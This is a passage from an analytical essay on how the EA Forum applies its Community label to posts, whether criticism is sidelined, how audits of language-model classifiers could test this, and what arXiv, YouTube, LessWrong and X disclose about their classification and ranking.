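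The EA Forum's definition means that some criticism will get the label. One of the four tests on the Forum's *Community* page covers posts about norms, attitudes or practices that the author wants to see more or less of in the community, and most criticism of the community fits that description. The test applies equally to posts that praise a practice and ask for more of it, but people probably write more posts asking a community to change than asking it to carry on.

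In the discussion of Kulveit's complaint, one participant said that criticism of effective altruism came with the Community label, which had somewhat reduced criticism on the Forum. Another replied that only criticism of the community should get the label, not criticism of the movement's ideas. The first participant then said, more carefully, that the Criticism and Community tags probably appeared together "a lot more than two randomly drawn tags", so making community posts less visible would disproportionately affect critical posts, even if nobody intended it.

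Critics' posts very likely do get the label more often than chance would predict, but that is a weak test. If 20% of posts carried one tag and 5% carried the other, chance alone would put both on 1% of posts. Any two tags on related subjects would appear together more often than that. It would be more useful to compare critical and favourable posts about the same kind of thing, such as a complaint about a conference and a cheerful report from one.

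The EA Forum has separate tags for different kinds of criticism. According to their pages, *Criticism of effective altruism* is for criticism of ideas, as opposed to organisations, causes, culture or particular pieces of work, and *Criticism of the effective altruism community* is for criticism of behaviour, norms and dynamics. If people used the tags as described, the Community label should appear on most posts with the second tag and few with the first.

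People don't use the criticism-of-ideas tag only for critics' posts. The tagged posts include a 66-minute critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism's work with local groups and a review of a charity evaluator, but also two replies to critics, "In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism" and "Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism". Someone who used the tag to find critical posts would count some of the movement's defenders among its critics. Anyone counting how many critical posts also get the label would have to read at least a sample of the posts.

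### Has anyone counted?

The participant who made the conjecture offered to test it on posts from 2023 and 2024, and promised to reconsider if the overlap was much smaller than for other major categories. No one seems to have published such a count. Several people have collected the data for other purposes, though, and some of their findings are relevant.

*EA EDA* (2024) counts the tags on posts from 2023. "Community" came third by number of posts and first by number of comments. Three tags for criticism, covering the movement's work, culture and organisations, were in the top ten by comments, but none was in the top ten by posts. Among tags used on at least 20 posts, the same three were in the top five by average karma. An older count, *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, also found that critical posts received the most upvotes and comments on average. One reader pointed out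 that the small number of critical posts could have made their averages more extreme.

These figures matter because Arepo suspects that attention makes a label more likely. If so, the quieter posts about the community will go unlabeled more often than the critical ones, and the result will be uneven even if every label applied is correct. Neither count shows that this happened, but it could plausibly cause unequal error without a biased model or a hostile operator.

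More recent projects have collected some of the data needed to answer this question, but haven't tried to answer it. Matt Brooks and two colleagues collected all the Forum's posts from 2024 and 2025, and one of the three had language models grade every fourth post on, among other things, how much debate it was likely to provoke and how famous its author was in the movement. If someone added the Community labels to this data, they could test whether provocative posts on a given topic get the label more often than calm ones. The team has offered to share its code and data.

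*EA Forum cards* shows that a model can also score stance. GPT-5.5 scored up to ten posts by each of 30 high-karma users on 41 scales, including one from harshly sceptical of effective altruist organisations to very trusting. These users are established, though, and any bias against critics might mainly affect people without a reputation. The prompt also includes each author's name and the post's karma, with an instruction not to let the name affect the score. It would be better to leave both out of an audit.

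The public file *eaforum 260506* contains 8,913 posts up to May 2026, with their votes and comments but not their tags. Someone could add the tags from the Forum's public interface, which supplied them for the 2023 count. Most of the remaining work is deciding by hand which posts are critical and which fit the criterion.

### Arepo's eighteen posts

Arepo's list is the best-known evidence about the labels. Eight of its eighteen posts had the label. Going by the titles, three of those eight dealt with accusations: the overview of whether effective altruism is neocolonial, an explanation of why Peter Thiel associates the movement with the Antichrist, and a working document on how Anthropic might have sped up AI development or weakened policy efforts. None of the other ten titles looks critical.

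If the eight labels had fallen at random on the eighteen posts, all three of those posts would have received one about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, but somebody chose the list of posts to make a point. One of the three sets out arguments on both sides, one explains somebody else's hostility, and one concerns a company, so none is a straightforward attack on the movement. If there is a pattern, it may be that labellers react to an accusation, whoever makes it.

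Other labelled posts are evidence against a bias towards good news. They include a celebration of 10,000 giving pledges, a retrospective on a summit in Santiago, and a question-and-answer session with recruiters. An operator trying to keep flattering posts in the main list would not have labelled these.

The unlabelled posts give some support to Arepo's worry about insiders. They include a notice about the EA Opportunities Board (which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs), a round-up of organisations' news, and a call for applications to a conference in Singapore. Leaving the first unlabelled is easy to defend, because a list of jobs and courses is useful to people with no interest in the community. The decision on the conference post is harder to defend, since staff had labelled the post about conference admissions a few months earlier.

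Arepo chose hard cases, so the list can't be used to estimate the system's overall error rate. If 90% of posts are easy to label, a list drawn from the other 10% will make the system look far worse than it is. But hard cases are a good place to look for bias, because almost any labeller will get the easy ones right. Taking every fifth unclear post from a given month would have been more informative than picking posts by hand.

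### Two posts about AI safety careers

In a comment on Arepo's post, Vaidehi Agarwalla gave what looks like a cleaner comparison. An opinion piece arguing that the AI safety pipeline had too many researchers got the Community label. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement, wrote a post in favour of more work to bring people into AI safety, and that post did not get the label.

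Both posts are about whether more people should enter a field, so the criterion should give the same result for both. Lorenzo Buonanno, the former moderator, reasoned that the post on AI safety talent should not get the label because someone who cared about AI safety but not about the effective altruism community would still be in its audience. His reasoning seems right, and it should also apply to the sceptical piece. Unless that piece contained much more about the community, its label was probably a false positive.

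The pair still can't show why, because the posts differ in stance, in the author's position and in their text, and any of these could have affected the label. The result could also be noise, meaning mistakes that are equally common for critical and favourable posts.

Random errors produce many pairs like this one. Suppose a classifier is given 100 pairs of similar posts, one critical and one favourable in each, and none of the posts fits the criterion. If it wrongly labels 10% of the posts at random, only the critical post will get the label in about nine pairs, and only the favourable post will get it in about nine others. A critic could publish the first nine as evidence of bias, and every example would be real. The other nine would probably go unmentioned, because people who write favourable posts have less reason to suspect bias.

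Random labeling errors also make authors lose readers, and they call for a more accurate classifier or clearer rules. Errors that fall more often on one side's posts are a different problem, because the forum's readers then see less from that side.

### Do the staff intend it?

The argument that the label is used against critics on purpose is weak. Vaintrob said she had worried at the time that the Community section would suppress useful criticism. Sarah Cheng, who then ran the Forum, told Kulveit that she was "quite supportive of criticism" and could see a case for changing the system to put more of it on the front page. Someone who often decided which posts counted as community wrote in the same discussion that they didn't think of the label as relegating a post, though they hadn't looked at the statistics. A labeller who believes this has little reason to use the label against critics.

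These are people's accounts of their own motives, so they deserve only moderate weight. The evidence that staff dislike drama is better. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), Cheng wrote that she felt sad that drama drove the most engagement and led to the worst comment sections. Someone can welcome criticism and dislike drama, but a labeller has to tell the two apart in each post, and a serious accusation against a well-known organisation is usually both. If the staff's preference affects critics, it probably does so in cases like these, without anyone deciding that critics should have fewer readers.

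### An audit that could settle it

Researchers already audit language models used for moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes fairness audits as checks for different treatment of demographic or identity groups, and cites one that covered 1,266 groups. A forum could pass every such check and still mislabel criticism, because critics of an institution aren't a demographic group. To detect this, an audit has to divide posts by their stance toward the institution.

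Auditors should also judge each post by the definition of the Community tag in force when the post appeared. The earliest definition covered posts about "EA philosophy", but later versions dropped this. A critique of the movement's ideas would therefore have qualified for the label then, but wouldn't now. Auditors should record each post's first label as well as its current one, because staff sometimes correct a label after a complaint.

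In the first part of the audit, people who don't work for the forum would read a random sample of real posts without seeing the author, karma, comments or existing label, and decide whether each post fits the criterion. Ideally they would include both admirers and critics of the movement's institutions, and a post would get a reference label only if the two groups agreed. Different readers would record whether each post is critical or favourable, so that nobody's view of the criticism affected their judgement of the topic. The auditors could then compare false positives and missed labels for critical and favourable posts. They should report separately on posts where the first readers disagreed, since bias is most likely to show there.

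Auditors would need a large sample. The worked example compares a false-positive rate of 20% with one of 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, auditors would need about 75 critical posts that don't fit the criterion and about 75 other posts that don't fit it. Only one post in twenty on that imaginary forum is critical and doesn't fit, so they would have to go through about 1,500 posts to find 75. To detect a gap of 10% against 5%, they would need about 435 of each, which means going through about 8,700 posts. If a smaller study found no difference, that would be weak evidence that none existed.

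The second part would use matched pairs. The auditors would rewrite a post so that only its stance changed, keeping the length, tone and evidence the same. For example, "The programme reached fewer people than its reports claimed" might become "The programme reached more people than its reports claimed". They would then run both versions through the forum's classifier with its actual prompt. Because the subject is the same, both versions should get the same label. The auditors can therefore detect unequal treatment before anyone has agreed on the correct label, and then use reference labels to find which version the classifier got wrong.

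Pairs could also swap the institution, but only for another of the same kind, such as one malaria charity for another, which shouldn't change the label. Replacing a malaria charity with the Centre for Effective Altruism might properly change it, because a post about the Centre is more likely to be about the community.

Suppose the auditors test 200 pairs, and both versions get the same label in 170 of them. If the differences in the remaining 30 are only noise, the critical version should get the label in about half of them. If the critical version gets it in 24 and the favourable version in 6, noise is a poor explanation, because noise alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in only about one in 700 audits.

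Running the pairs under several prompts would help find the cause. *Polarization by Default* (2026) does this for models that choose posts for a feed, comparing the posts they select with the full pool. On X, right-leaning posts were the largest group in the pool, but the models over-represented left-leaning ones, and this largely persisted when the prompt changed. On average, the models also preferred negative and toxic posts, though this depended more on the prompt. That preference is a reason not to assume that a model will hide conflict by default, although choosing posts is a different task from labelling them.

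For the Community label, the obvious change to try is removing the test about an ongoing "conversation, scandal or discourse". If critical versions then stopped getting extra labels, the wording would be the likely cause, and the staff could fix it by editing a sentence. If the gap remained, they would need to look at the model or the rest of the prompt. An outsider could do most of the analysis of real posts with public data, but running the matched pairs requires the forum's prompt and the name of its model, so the staff would have to run them or publish both.

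## Letting authors classify their own posts

A post's author already knows what it is mainly about, while staff and software have to work it out. If the post mentions an old scandal as an example, a model or a hurried moderator may mistake the scandal for the subject. Self-classification, in which the author chooses the category, would use the author's knowledge. It would also prevent the operator's staff, if they want a calmer page, from settling unclear cases to suit that preference, because they would no longer decide those cases.

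Authors can also label their posts sooner than anyone else can. When the EA Forum introduced its Community section in February 2023, the user Larks, replying to Lizka and colleagues, suggested letting authors label their own posts. Otherwise every post about the community would spend a few hours on the front page before a moderator noticed it.

But authors also know the label's disadvantages, and they can avoid it without lying. The four tests are worded loosely enough that an author can sincerely decide an essay about the movement's hiring habits is really about doing good. The staff foresaw this in 2023 and allowed only moderators and their helpers to apply the label.

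The Forum later partly relaxed this rule. By August 2025, authors could add the label to their own posts when publishing them, according to Lorenzo Buonanno in the discussion under Arepo's complaint. Nothing suggests that they could remove a label a moderator had added. The change therefore let authors choose the smaller audience that came with the label, which saved moderators some work without reducing their power to impose it.

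### When honesty pays

Suppose a post fits the label and its author cares only about readers. Leaving the label off gains b readers if nobody notices. A moderator notices with probability q, and the author then loses that gain and pays a further penalty worth c readers. Honesty pays at least as well as dodging when:

q × c ≥ (1 − q) × b

If b is 500 and q is 0.25, the right-hand side is 375, so c must be at least 1,500 readers. The required penalty falls quickly as moderators catch more of the dodging.

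| Chance of being caught (q) | Penalty needed when dodging gains 500 readers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4,500 |
| 0.25 | 1,500 |
| 0.50 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 167 |
| 0.90 | 56 |

Putting the label back doesn't count towards c, because the author ends up where they would have been if they had labelled the post honestly. If a moderator never does more than that, an author risks no penalty by trying to dodge the label. In practice, c also includes embarrassment, which may matter a good deal on a forum where an author's colleagues and funders read the posts.

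The penalty must be larger when moderation is slow, because posts are most prominent in their first hours. If an author who misclassifies a post gains half the extra readers before a moderator acts, the penalty in the example rises from 1,500 to 1,750.

A heavy penalty also affects honest authors. An author who believes a post doesn't fit the label, but isn't sure the moderator will agree, risks losing 2,000 readers by leaving it off: 500 from the label and 1,500 from the penalty. If the author puts the chance of disagreement above a quarter, the expected loss is more than the 500 readers lost by accepting the label. A penalty large enough to deter authors from dodging the label would therefore also push borderline essays into the Community section without any action by a moderator. These would probably include critical essays, since criticism of the movement's ideas is often close to criticism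 of its people.

Larks suggested a gentler approach, rewarding authors for labelling correctly to offset the lost visibility, but doubted it was viable. In the example, a reward worth 200 readers would reduce the necessary penalty to 700, and one worth 375 would remove the need for a penalty. The operator could also reduce the visibility that labelled posts lose. The Forum did the opposite in 2026 with *The Featured page*, which increased that loss.

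Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a fuller model of a similar problem, in which creators decide whether to disclose that they used AI. Viewers value work less when it has an AI label, detection is imperfect, and creators caught hiding their use of AI lose trust and are penalized. Requiring disclosure benefits the platform only when AI work is moderately valuable and moderately cheap to make. Creators as a group lose from the requirement even when the platform gains. The conditions under which the platform benefits depend on the economics of AI content and may not carry over to forums. The loss to creators probably does carry over, because the operator gets a tidier page while authors lose readers.

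### The Forum's proposals

After the dispute over his essay on charity, Kulveit thought the decision should be mostly up to authors, perhaps with more emphasis on correct classification in the interface. Clearer prompts would help authors who are confused, but not those who deliberately avoid the correct classification. Splitting the four tests into separate questions might help a little more, since a false answer to a specific question is harder to excuse than an unticked box.

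Arepo proposed letting users apply the label again, with a threshold, a delay or both to stop posts moving back and forth between the two lists. Another user, Jason, objected that this might become "voting by a different name", because people would be less likely to label posts they liked. A critic of a popular organisation would then face its supporters' judgement in both the karma and the label. A delay would also leave every post unlabelled during its most valuable hours. With a threshold, widely read posts would be labelled sooner than obscure ones, which would worsen the unevenness that Arepo already suspected.

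Jason preferred stewards, whether elected or appointed, who were independent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. This addresses the worry about the Centre judging posts about itself. But if users elect the stewards, the majority's view of its critics will affect who is chosen, and if someone appoints them, it matters who does. Larks thought the Forum's team should reject nearly all requests for additional bureaucracy. That seems too sweeping, but volunteers would have to look at posts every day, and a short-staffed site may struggle to organise them.

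Cotton-Barratt's language model with a public prompt would decide instantly and let outsiders check the criteria. After Aldred replied that no model had been accurate enough, Cotton-Barratt asked whether the team had written detailed prompts with structured steps or had only asked a good model to get it right in one go. The thread contains no answer, so the prompts may be as much to blame for the inaccuracy as the models. A public prompt also lets authors run a draft through the model and edit it until the label disappears. Some would change what the post was about, which is fair, but others would only delete the references that triggered the label, as Kulveit planned to do with his links.

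### How accurate are authors' own labels?

Nobody seems to have measured this for the Community label. The closest evidence comes from the Forum's disclosure rule for AI-written text. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) required a note at the top of the post from 7 May, and the Forum dropped the requirement eight weeks later. Some authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had edited it substantially.

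This is roughly what one would expect from the incentives. Tremlett had wanted disclosure to discourage AI drafting slightly. A commenter, Austin, complained that the warning box was scaring people into disclosing every use of AI, and Cotton-Barratt expected some authors to work in ways that avoided the disclaimer even if their posts got worse. Tremlett and Francis gave no counts, though, and some of the over-disclosure may have come from confusion about the rule.

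The Forum could drop self-labelling here because its moderators trusted Pangram's scores, but they have no equally trusted detector for posts about the community. The failed trial is a good reason to check authors' labels, but it gives little reason to think software would choose the Community label better than authors do.

People also label inconsistently when they have nothing to gain. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), 15 people who make online content played the editor of a magazine on Instagram and chose a label for how AI had been used in each of three images. For an image of an airstrike generated entirely by AI, nine chose "scene simulation" and the other six split between four labels. For a photograph of graves that AI had only enhanced, the most common label got six votes. Only 23 of the 45 answers matched the most common label for the image. One participant chose "audio cleanup" for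 all three images, none of which had sound.

The participants hadn't made the images and relied on reporters' descriptions, so they lacked the knowledge that is supposed to make authors good labellers. They also chose from many labels, and people would agree more often on a yes-or-no question. Still, the study gives reason not to treat every wrong label as an attempt to cheat.

Vague rules make the problem worse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 18 social platforms with policies on disclosing or labelling AI material, and found only two, OnlyFans and Pixabay, that require authors to disclose all of it. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, exempts images that are mainly the artist's own work with a "small, insignificant" AI component, and the artist has to decide what is insignificant. Authors have to make similar judgements when they apply the Community label's tests.

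### arXiv, where moderators can move a paper

For decades, authors and moderators have shared the work of classifying papers on arXiv, a free repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, often before peer review. Authors choose a subject category, such as hep-th for theoretical particle physics, and a moderator can move the paper to another. The moderators are active scientists who usually judge by the title and abstract, as arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, explains in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017). According to the site's page for *volunteer moderators*, they typically review ten papers a day in about ten minutes.

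Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, interviewed Ginsparg and five moderators. One moderator had rejected three to five papers in ten years but moved papers to other categories "rather frequently". This suggests authors often choose a category the moderators disagree with, but nobody gave a rate.

A classifier helps the moderators by comparing a paper's technical vocabulary with the vocabulary typical of each category and showing them its scores. The moderators liked it, though one said they didn't always follow its suggestions. Reyes-Galindo points out a possible feedback loop, because arXiv updates the classifier partly based on moderators' decisions, which the classifier's earlier suggestions may have influenced.

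The classifier also seemed to detect quality, which surprised Ginsparg because it was designed to sort papers by topic. Papers that matched no category were often fringe work. Such papers can end up in general physics, which the site presented as one more subject, although in practice it was for papers that no specialist community wanted. Many physicists thought of it as the place for crackpots.

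Most of the complaints Reyes-Galindo collected concern the general physics category. A physicist he calls Sisyphus had published in hep-th for years and then submitted a paper that had already appeared in a conference volume. The moderators listed it under general physics. Sisyphus assumed that some gatekeeper wanted to reduce its impact, but added "I don't know". Asked about another author's move to general physics, Ginsparg said it was "not a devastating black mark". He also said that he would have had great difficulty moving a paper by someone from that author's institution, because people there had already passed so many filters. A paper by someone without that affiliation would presumably have been easier to move.

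Even authors whose papers had been moved conceded that arXiv works well most of the time. That is decent evidence that authors on a large site for experts can make the initial choice of category. But most arXiv categories differ only in subject, so an author loses little if a paper ends up in a neighbouring one. The Community label is more like general physics, the category that loses authors readers and causes the disputes.

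arXiv's appeals are a weak model for a forum. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, authors must explain how their paper fits the category they want, but they don't get detailed feedback in return. Most appeals take up to two weeks. If a paper is already public when its category changes, arXiv doesn't announce it in the new one. An author can thus win the argument without reaching the readers who would have seen the announcement.

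### YouTube, where a creator's record counts

YouTube has creators use a questionnaire to rate their own videos against its rules on what advertisers will accept, and a bad rating reduces or removes a video's advertising income. Digiday's *YouTube tries asking creators to rate their own videos* reported that the company first tried the questionnaire with 15 creators. When YouTube extended it in 2019, it said it wanted fewer videos to lose their advertising wrongly (Tubefilter, 2019).

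YouTube asks creators what a video contains and works out its expected advertising status from their answers. It then shows each creator a table with their own rating next to the company's, and whether software or a person made the company's decision. A creator can ask for a human review of an automated decision and see where the reviewer disagreed. After about 20 videos, YouTube can usually say how accurate the creator is.

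YouTube uses a creator's record of rating videos accurately to decide whether to act first on the creator's rating or its own. YouTube's *Uploading videos to monetize with ads* explains that a creator with a good record can publish and earn immediately while the system looks for discrepancies, most of which it finds within an hour. For newcomers and creators with a poor record, YouTube relies more on its own software, and the video can't earn from advertising until the checks finish. "Repeated, egregious inaccuracies" can lead YouTube to review a creator's place in the programme that pays them.

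This gives creators a lasting reason to be honest, because a dishonest rating could affect how YouTube treats their later videos. It also spares creators who make occasional mistakes. But YouTube doesn't publish an overall accuracy figure on these pages, so it isn't clear how honest the ratings are.

A forum would have trouble copying the system. Few people write 20 posts, and someone who joins to publish a single criticism has no record to earn trust with or to protect. The system also measures accuracy by whether the creator agreed with YouTube. If a forum's staff tended to treat criticism as community talk, authors would get better records by learning the staff's habits than by following the published criterion.

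One YouTube experiment would transfer more easily to a forum. eMarketer's *YouTube will manually review videos with ‘limited or no ads’* describes a trial with a small number of creators in which every such rating automatically went to a human reviewer. On a forum, a person would recheck every label that reduced an author's readership, whether or not the author knew whom to ask.

### Letting the author's label stand

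These pieces suggest a mixed design. The author classifies the post, and that choice stands unless a reviewer overturns it and gives reasons. A language model can check each post against the criterion and refer any mismatch to the reviewer, but it can't move the post.

In the invented example at the start, the classifier with the lower threshold labelled 90 of the 100 posts that fitted the criterion and 45 that didn't. Suppose authors had already labelled 60 of those 90 and nobody else had used the label. The reviewer would need to read the other 75 posts that the model flagged, which would take twelve and a half hours at ten minutes each. A careful reviewer would keep the 45 mislabelled posts from being sidelined and catch 30 of the 40 authors who had left the label off. q would then be 0.75, so the penalty needed to deter dodging would fall to 167 readers, and the embarrassment of a public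 correction might be enough.

The design also lets the author's classification stand when a reviewer can't say which test a post meets. Under this rule, Kulveit's essay would have stayed in the main list.

An operator's preference could still influence the reviewers, particularly if they are the same staff. But to act on it, they would have to overrule an author and give a reason, and outsiders could count how often they overruled critics and admirers. At present, an unclear case can go against an author without any written explanation. Reasons would help only if they were specific. "This post concerns an ongoing discourse" would fit many essays on the Forum. If reviewers had to quote the passages that made a post mainly about the community, they would sometimes find none.

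Some dodgers would get a few hours on the front page before a reviewer reached them. That seems acceptable if it avoids sidelining the 45 others. If the Forum penalised only repeated and blatant dodging, people with borderline posts would have little reason to label them just to be safe. Reviewers will also overturn some labels wrongly. When they reverse such a decision, the site should count the post's age from the reversal, or the post will regain its place only after most readers have gone.

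## What platforms reveal about their criteria

If a reviewer has to quote the passages that put a post in a category, the post's author learns something about how the site applies its rule. An operator can reveal much more. People use the word "transparency" for at least five kinds of disclosure, each of which addresses a different complaint.

| What the operator publishes | What an outsider can check | What can still go wrong unnoticed |
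|---|---|---|
| The written criterion | Whether a label is defensible under the rule | The model may be working from different words |
| The exact prompt | Whether the instructions match the criterion or add something to it | The model may not follow the prompt |
| The model and threshold | Whether the same post gets the same label when someone else runs it | The result may be repeatable and still biased |
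| The reason for one decision | Whether the operator got the facts about that post right | Similar posts may get different treatment |
| Error rates for different kinds of post | Whether critics' posts get more wrong labels | The people who set the reference answers may share the operator's bias |

An author who knows only the criterion can argue that a label doesn't fit, as Kulveit did, but can't tell whether the prompt, the model or a moderator caused it. An author who also has the prompt, the model and the threshold can repeat the decision and change one thing at a time. Checking whether critics in general get worse treatment requires error rates, which the two forums and X don't appear to publish.

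### LessWrong's front page

LessWrong has a public guide to what belongs on its front page, but the classifier that makes the initial decision has no written instructions. A user asked the team for written criteria and suggested having a language model work through them step by step. The team could get a first version by adjusting the prompt until the model's decisions matched the classifier's. A team member replied that moderators check every decision anyway, and the user agreed that the change would be a minor improvement and that a classifier plus review was "fine enough".

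The team member is right that the classifier adds no secrecy if a person really decides each case. But the criteria weren't fully clear before, since the moderators had disagreed about them. A reviewer who sees the classifier's answer first may also be more reluctant to disagree with it. LessWrong could test this by having moderators decide one post in twenty without seeing the classifier's answer, and could publish how often they overturn it on the rest.

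The user's idea of matching a prompt to the classifier is more useful than either of them recognized. If the team found that the wording of the public guide reproduced 85% of the classifier's decisions, and that adding "keep out posts likely to start an argument" raised this to 95%, it would learn that its past decisions tracked controversy more closely than the guide implies. This wouldn't prove that any moderator had followed such a rule, because a different sentence might match the decisions equally well. But it would still be the easiest way to find out what a trained classifier has learned, and the team wouldn't have to replace the classifier.

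### Publishing the prompt

Cotton-Barratt's public prompt for the Community label would let anyone repeat a decision. An author could run a post through the prompt ten times and count how often it received the label, then delete the clause about an ongoing "conversation, scandal or discourse" and run the test again. If the post received the label nine times with the clause and once without it, the clause would be the likely cause of the label. One person could run the same test on 200 posts in a weekend.

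For this to work, the operator also has to name the exact version of the model and list everything the model receives with the post, such as the author's name or karma. Prompts change, so the operator needs a dated public log of the changes and a record of which version produced each label. The operator should also keep the model's original answers, since nobody can rerun a model after the AI company retires it.

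Some authors will game a published prompt, but keeping the prompt secret doesn't prevent this. Kulveit planned to cut his links without seeing a prompt, because Cheng had told him which test his essay had probably met. Secrecy limits gaming to authors who can get an explanation from the staff or who know the site's habits well, and a newcomer with a criticism is unlikely to have either advantage.

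Gaming also matters less for a topic label than for a spam filter. A spammer who learns the rule can send a million messages that narrowly avoid it, while a forum author can get one essay into the main list, under their own name, and a moderator can still move it. An operator that is still worried could publish each prompt three months late, so that outsiders could audit old decisions but authors couldn't use the current prompt to edit a draft.

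The other objection, that a prompt doesn't explain what a model does, is correct. In the evidence on definitions, some models kept making the same mistakes after researchers put the correct definition in the prompt. Palla and colleagues note that even operators have trouble verifying that a prompt conveys their intent, and usually have to compare the model's decisions with people's. Outsiders need the prompt to make that comparison themselves, so the objection isn't a reason to keep it private.

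A published prompt would also let anyone check, without an experiment, whether the staff had written an instruction to sideline quarrels that isn't in the criterion. If they hadn't, people could look at the model or the corrections instead.

### What X has released

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to release all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see on X, and to repeat the release every four weeks. The code released ten days later described a ranking model that predicts fifteen things a viewer might do with a post, such as liking, replying to or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. According to PPC Land (2026), X left out the weights, the trained model, the training data and the code for advertisements. X called the published model "representative" of the one it used internally, apart from some "specific scaling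 optimizations".

X calls the ranking model "Grok-based", a name that has misled people because X's chatbot is also called Grok. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the 15 May release, explains that X adapted the model's design from Grok-1, an older language model. The ranking model learns from records of who engaged with what, represents posts and people by numerical codes, and doesn't appear to read the words of a post.

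The May release added Grox, software that does read posts. Aras examined its files in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* and found that Grox gives a post a quality score, topic categories and a score for "slop" (slang for low-effort material, often made with AI). Grox also scores replies from 0 to 3. The file for the quality score has "banger" (slang for an excellent post) in its name and refers to a prompt in a folder that X didn't include. The folders for Grox's settings and models were also missing.

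Outsiders know that X has a language model judge quality, but not what X told the model to count as quality. The published code is consistent with an instruction to prefer constructive posts, which would hurt some critics, or with one to prefer original evidence, which would help others.

The release of 13 August made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *What’s missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists Grox's prompts, some rule files and the live ranking model's trained parameters as withheld. X had also replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99, so a reader can see that a cutoff exists but not its value.

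More releases followed in the autumn. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's account of the changes up to about the start of December, covers new labels, weights and switches but mentions no prompts. X's sister operation SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, has published prompts of another kind, in a public collection covering its chatbot and the account that answers questions on X. In September 2026, the collection's last update was about ten months old.

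#### Whether the public code is the live code

Commenters on Slashdot doubted that X runs the code it publishes. One expected the general code to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can push while the system is running. Mick found something similar. X had added labels for posts that fish for replies, and explained in its notes that these posts would earn no points for predicted replies. But the final switch controlling this wasn't in the public code. Mick guessed that it was on, because otherwise X would have little reason to look up the labels, but couldn't confirm it.

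In July, Musk announced that X would release all its code after a security review and invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). No such check seems to have been published by early December. It would be more useful than another release of code, because outsiders can't compare the code with the live system without the company's help.

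#### Weights that move

Published numbers also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, which discussed the ranking formula Twitter released in 2023, pointed out that platforms often adjust their weights, so a published table stays useful only if the company keeps updating it. X has recently been better at updating its weights, and Mick could track the one on a predicted "not interested" click from −43.2 in August to −55.72 at the time of writing.

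X's penalty for unwelcome posts rose, but it fell relative to the weight on a like, from about 86 times that weight to about 79 times. This happened because the weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 in August to 0.708. The penalty alone would suggest that X had become harsher towards unwelcome posts.

Outsiders have made worse mistakes with these figures. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, describes a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The number comes from dividing the weight on a report, 234, by the weight on a like, 0.5. But the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have. X added a long comment to the code to explain this.

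#### Finding out about your own posts

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that in August X also began letting people check their own posts for restrictions. According to the TechCrunch report on Slashdot, people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file from the app's settings. It contains aggregate statistics and shows whether X applied any labels to their account or posts during the past calendar month.

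This is more than either forum offers automatically, and it would show an author whether a post sank because nobody liked it or because X had labelled it. But the label's name doesn't explain why X applied it, so someone who learns that a post counted as spam still doesn't know which sentence caused it. Anyone who posts fewer than ten times a month can't get the file.

X's published code reveals one choice that operators usually don't disclose. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X applies 26 more checks to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the viewer follows. Some of the extra checks use "high recall" spam classifiers, which catch more spam but also wrongly flag more legitimate posts. X has in effect decided that wrongly hiding a stranger's post is a small loss. That is a reasonable decision for spam, and because X published it, people who disagree can see what to dispute.

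### Does X demote negative posts?

People who give advice on how to get seen on X often claim that Grok reads the tone of each post and pushes negative ones down. Dataconomy reported that after the January release, a post with more than 350,000 views urged people to "raise the vibrations of X". The researcher John Thickstun said people "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released".

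The published ranking formula doesn't support the claim, because none of the fifteen predictions in *X For You Feed Algorithm* concerns tone or sentiment. Tone can affect the score only by changing the model's predictions of what a viewer will do, which can raise or lower the score. The table uses three of the August weights with invented probabilities.

| | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | "Not interested" (−43.2) | Score |
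|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 4% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.023 |
| Angry post, shown to someone who enjoys arguments | 3% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.079 |
| Angry post, shown to someone who avoids them | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | −0.161 |

The angry post ranks above the calm one for the first kind of viewer and last for the second. A Stanford-led study described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. That would be surprising if X were successfully demoting negativity.

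X's code includes a penalty for what it calls "negativity". Mick describes a 70% cut to the score of a stranger's post that gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. The penalty was switched off at the time. It doesn't depend on tone, so it would apply to a polite post linking to an audit of a charity, with 1,000 likes and 80 reposts, but not to a furious post that people like but don't share.

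That would be a poor way to find negative posts, but it shows that somebody at X wanted less negativity in the feed. They chose a measure that would also catch well-sourced criticism, and so far they haven't turned it on. Nobody outside X would have known this without the code.

According to Mick, once X has labelled a post as an insult aimed at people, it keeps the post out of the "For You" feed of anyone who doesn't follow the author. How this affects critics depends on how Grok distinguishes insulting a person from accusing them of something, which the missing prompts might show. The quality score could also take tone into account, but nobody outside X can tell whether it does.

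The popular version of the claim is unsupported, but a narrower version about insults is probably right. Most of the evidence comes from two outsiders who used AI to help them read a very large body of code. They read releases from different months, and they give the same weight for a report but different weights for a like. Neither could see the live system.

### Preferences inside the trained model

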